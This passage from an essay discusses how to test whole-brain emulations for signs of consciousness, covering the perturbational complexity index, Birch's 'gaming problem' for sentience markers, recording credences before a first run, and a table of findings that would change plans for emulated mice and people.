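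Another test comes from research on patients who can't respond. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record how electrical activity spreads, and calculate a score, called the perturbational complexity index, from how far a computer can compress the recording. When someone is awake or dreaming, the response is widespread and varied, so the recording doesn't compress much. In dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics, the response stays local or looks much the same everywhere, so the recording compresses easily. An experimenter could simulate the pulse in an emulation and calculate the same index.

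If an emulated person behaved normally but failed these tests, because an anaesthetic had no effect or a pulse produced only a simple local response, the emulation would probably lack some of the organisation that separates waking from unconsciousness. That would be a good reason to check its synapses and try a finer level of detail.

Passing tests for signs of consciousness would tell the builder less about an emulation than about a living brain. Researchers learned what these signs mean from living human brains, which always have the chemistry that substrate theorists think consciousness requires. A substrate theorist expects a good emulation to show every sign and feel nothing. The problem is especially clear with the complexity index, which was inspired by integrated information theory. On that theory, a high score for a living brain is evidence about the brain's own causal structure,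 but the same score for an emulation describes the simulated brain and leaves the causal structure of the computer running it unmeasured.

The tests are also a poor way to show that an emulation has no experiences. Birch points out that failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it had it been there. A damaged mouse emulation, for example, might give a simple response to a pulse and still be in pain.

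### The gaming problem

Signs of sentience lose their value as evidence if a system shows them because people treat them as signs. Birch calls this the gaming problem. His simplest example is a robot patient at Imperial College London, built to help train doctors. Its face takes on a pained expression when someone presses too hard. It does this only because its makers copied the expression from people, but a visitor who hadn't been told this might think the robot was suffering.

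Large language models have a more serious version of the problem. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, which cont. plenty of information about what makes a description of a feeling convincing. A model can therefore produce a convincing description without having the feeling, and without anyone intending to deceive. Birch compares this to oil companies that meet the published criteria for environmentally friendly investments, which no longer shows much once companies know the criteria.

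Birch thinks the problem doesn't arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains, because neither a mouse nor its emulation knows which behaviours scientists look for. If the emulated mouse guards an injured paw, it does so because of wiring copied from a real mouse, so he would take the evidence at face value, as he would for the original animal.

This is right for a pure emulation, but builders will be tempted to take short cuts. Recordings never determine every parameter, so the team has to choose the rest. If it adjusts them until the emulation gets the right score on the complexity index, the score is no longer evidence. The same problem arises if the team replaces a region damaged by the scan with a network trained to imitate the animal's behaviour. To avoid this, the team should set aside some tests from the start and never use them to adjust the model.

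Human emulations are a harder case, which Birch's statement doesn't cover. A person knows what would persuade a doctor, and an emulated person who feared deletion would have a strong motive to be persuasive. But the emulation would have got its knowledge and motives, like everything else about it, from the original, so its sincerity would be about as easy to judge as any other person's. We still wouldn't know whether a sincere emulation is conscious, and better lie detection wouldn't help us find out.

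Birch proposes looking beyond a language model's behavior for "deep computational markers" of consciousness, such as a global broadcast that the system has developed by itself. Checking for these markers should be easier in an emulation, because its parts correspond to known parts of a brain and its operators can read them all.

### Deciding in advance

A test may show that the chosen level was too coarse, and nobody can scan the same brain twice, so a builder should preserve and scan the brain in more detail than they plan to simulate. For the same reason, the original images are worth keeping along with the wiring that software has traced from them.

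In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a survey of people who work on preserving brains, 81% of those who answered agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths. The same proportion said that being able to trace the wiring in sampled parts of a brain would convince them that most memories and the information critical to identity had survived. But one respondent who broadly accepted this view added that molecular details "should not be ignored", another wanted the locations and types of receptors, and 19% said that no measurement of this kind would convince them. This is a small group with a stake in the subject, but their doubts are a reason to keep the molecules too, which takes little extra effort and would help if the wiring turns out not to be enough.

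The builder should also write down their credences, and the reasons for them, before the first run. Otherwise it will be easy to adjust the credences later to suit a sale or a deadline. A dated record lets other people check whether any later change was based on new evidence.

The same record should list which findings would change the plan. The examples below cover the two cases from the previous section, a mouse for drug tests and a person's preserved brain.

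| Finding | Emulated mouse | Emulated person |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified model departs from the reference model under stress or drugs | Restore the missing detail if the experiment depends on it | Plan a finer run |
| A simplified model passes every test, including those kept back from fitting | Use the coarser model, without raising the cap on runs | Consider a coarser run if waiting for a finer one is risky |
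| An anaesthetic doesn't have its usual effect on brain activity | Check the parameters before trusting any drug result | Check the parameters, then plan a finer run |
| A model meant to feel nothing turns out to have a brain-wide broadcast | Halt, and treat it as a mouse | Does not apply |
| Activity resembles severe pain or a seizure | Halt, and give virtual pain relief before any restart | Pause, and repair the fault before restarting |
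| Experiments strongly support a substrate view | Lower the credence, but keep cheap precautions | Stop paying for finer software, and keep the scan for other hardware |

Each entry should include a number where possible, such as how large a departure from the reference model counts as failure. The record should also name someone outside the project who can stop the experiment, because the people running it usually have the most to lose if it stops.
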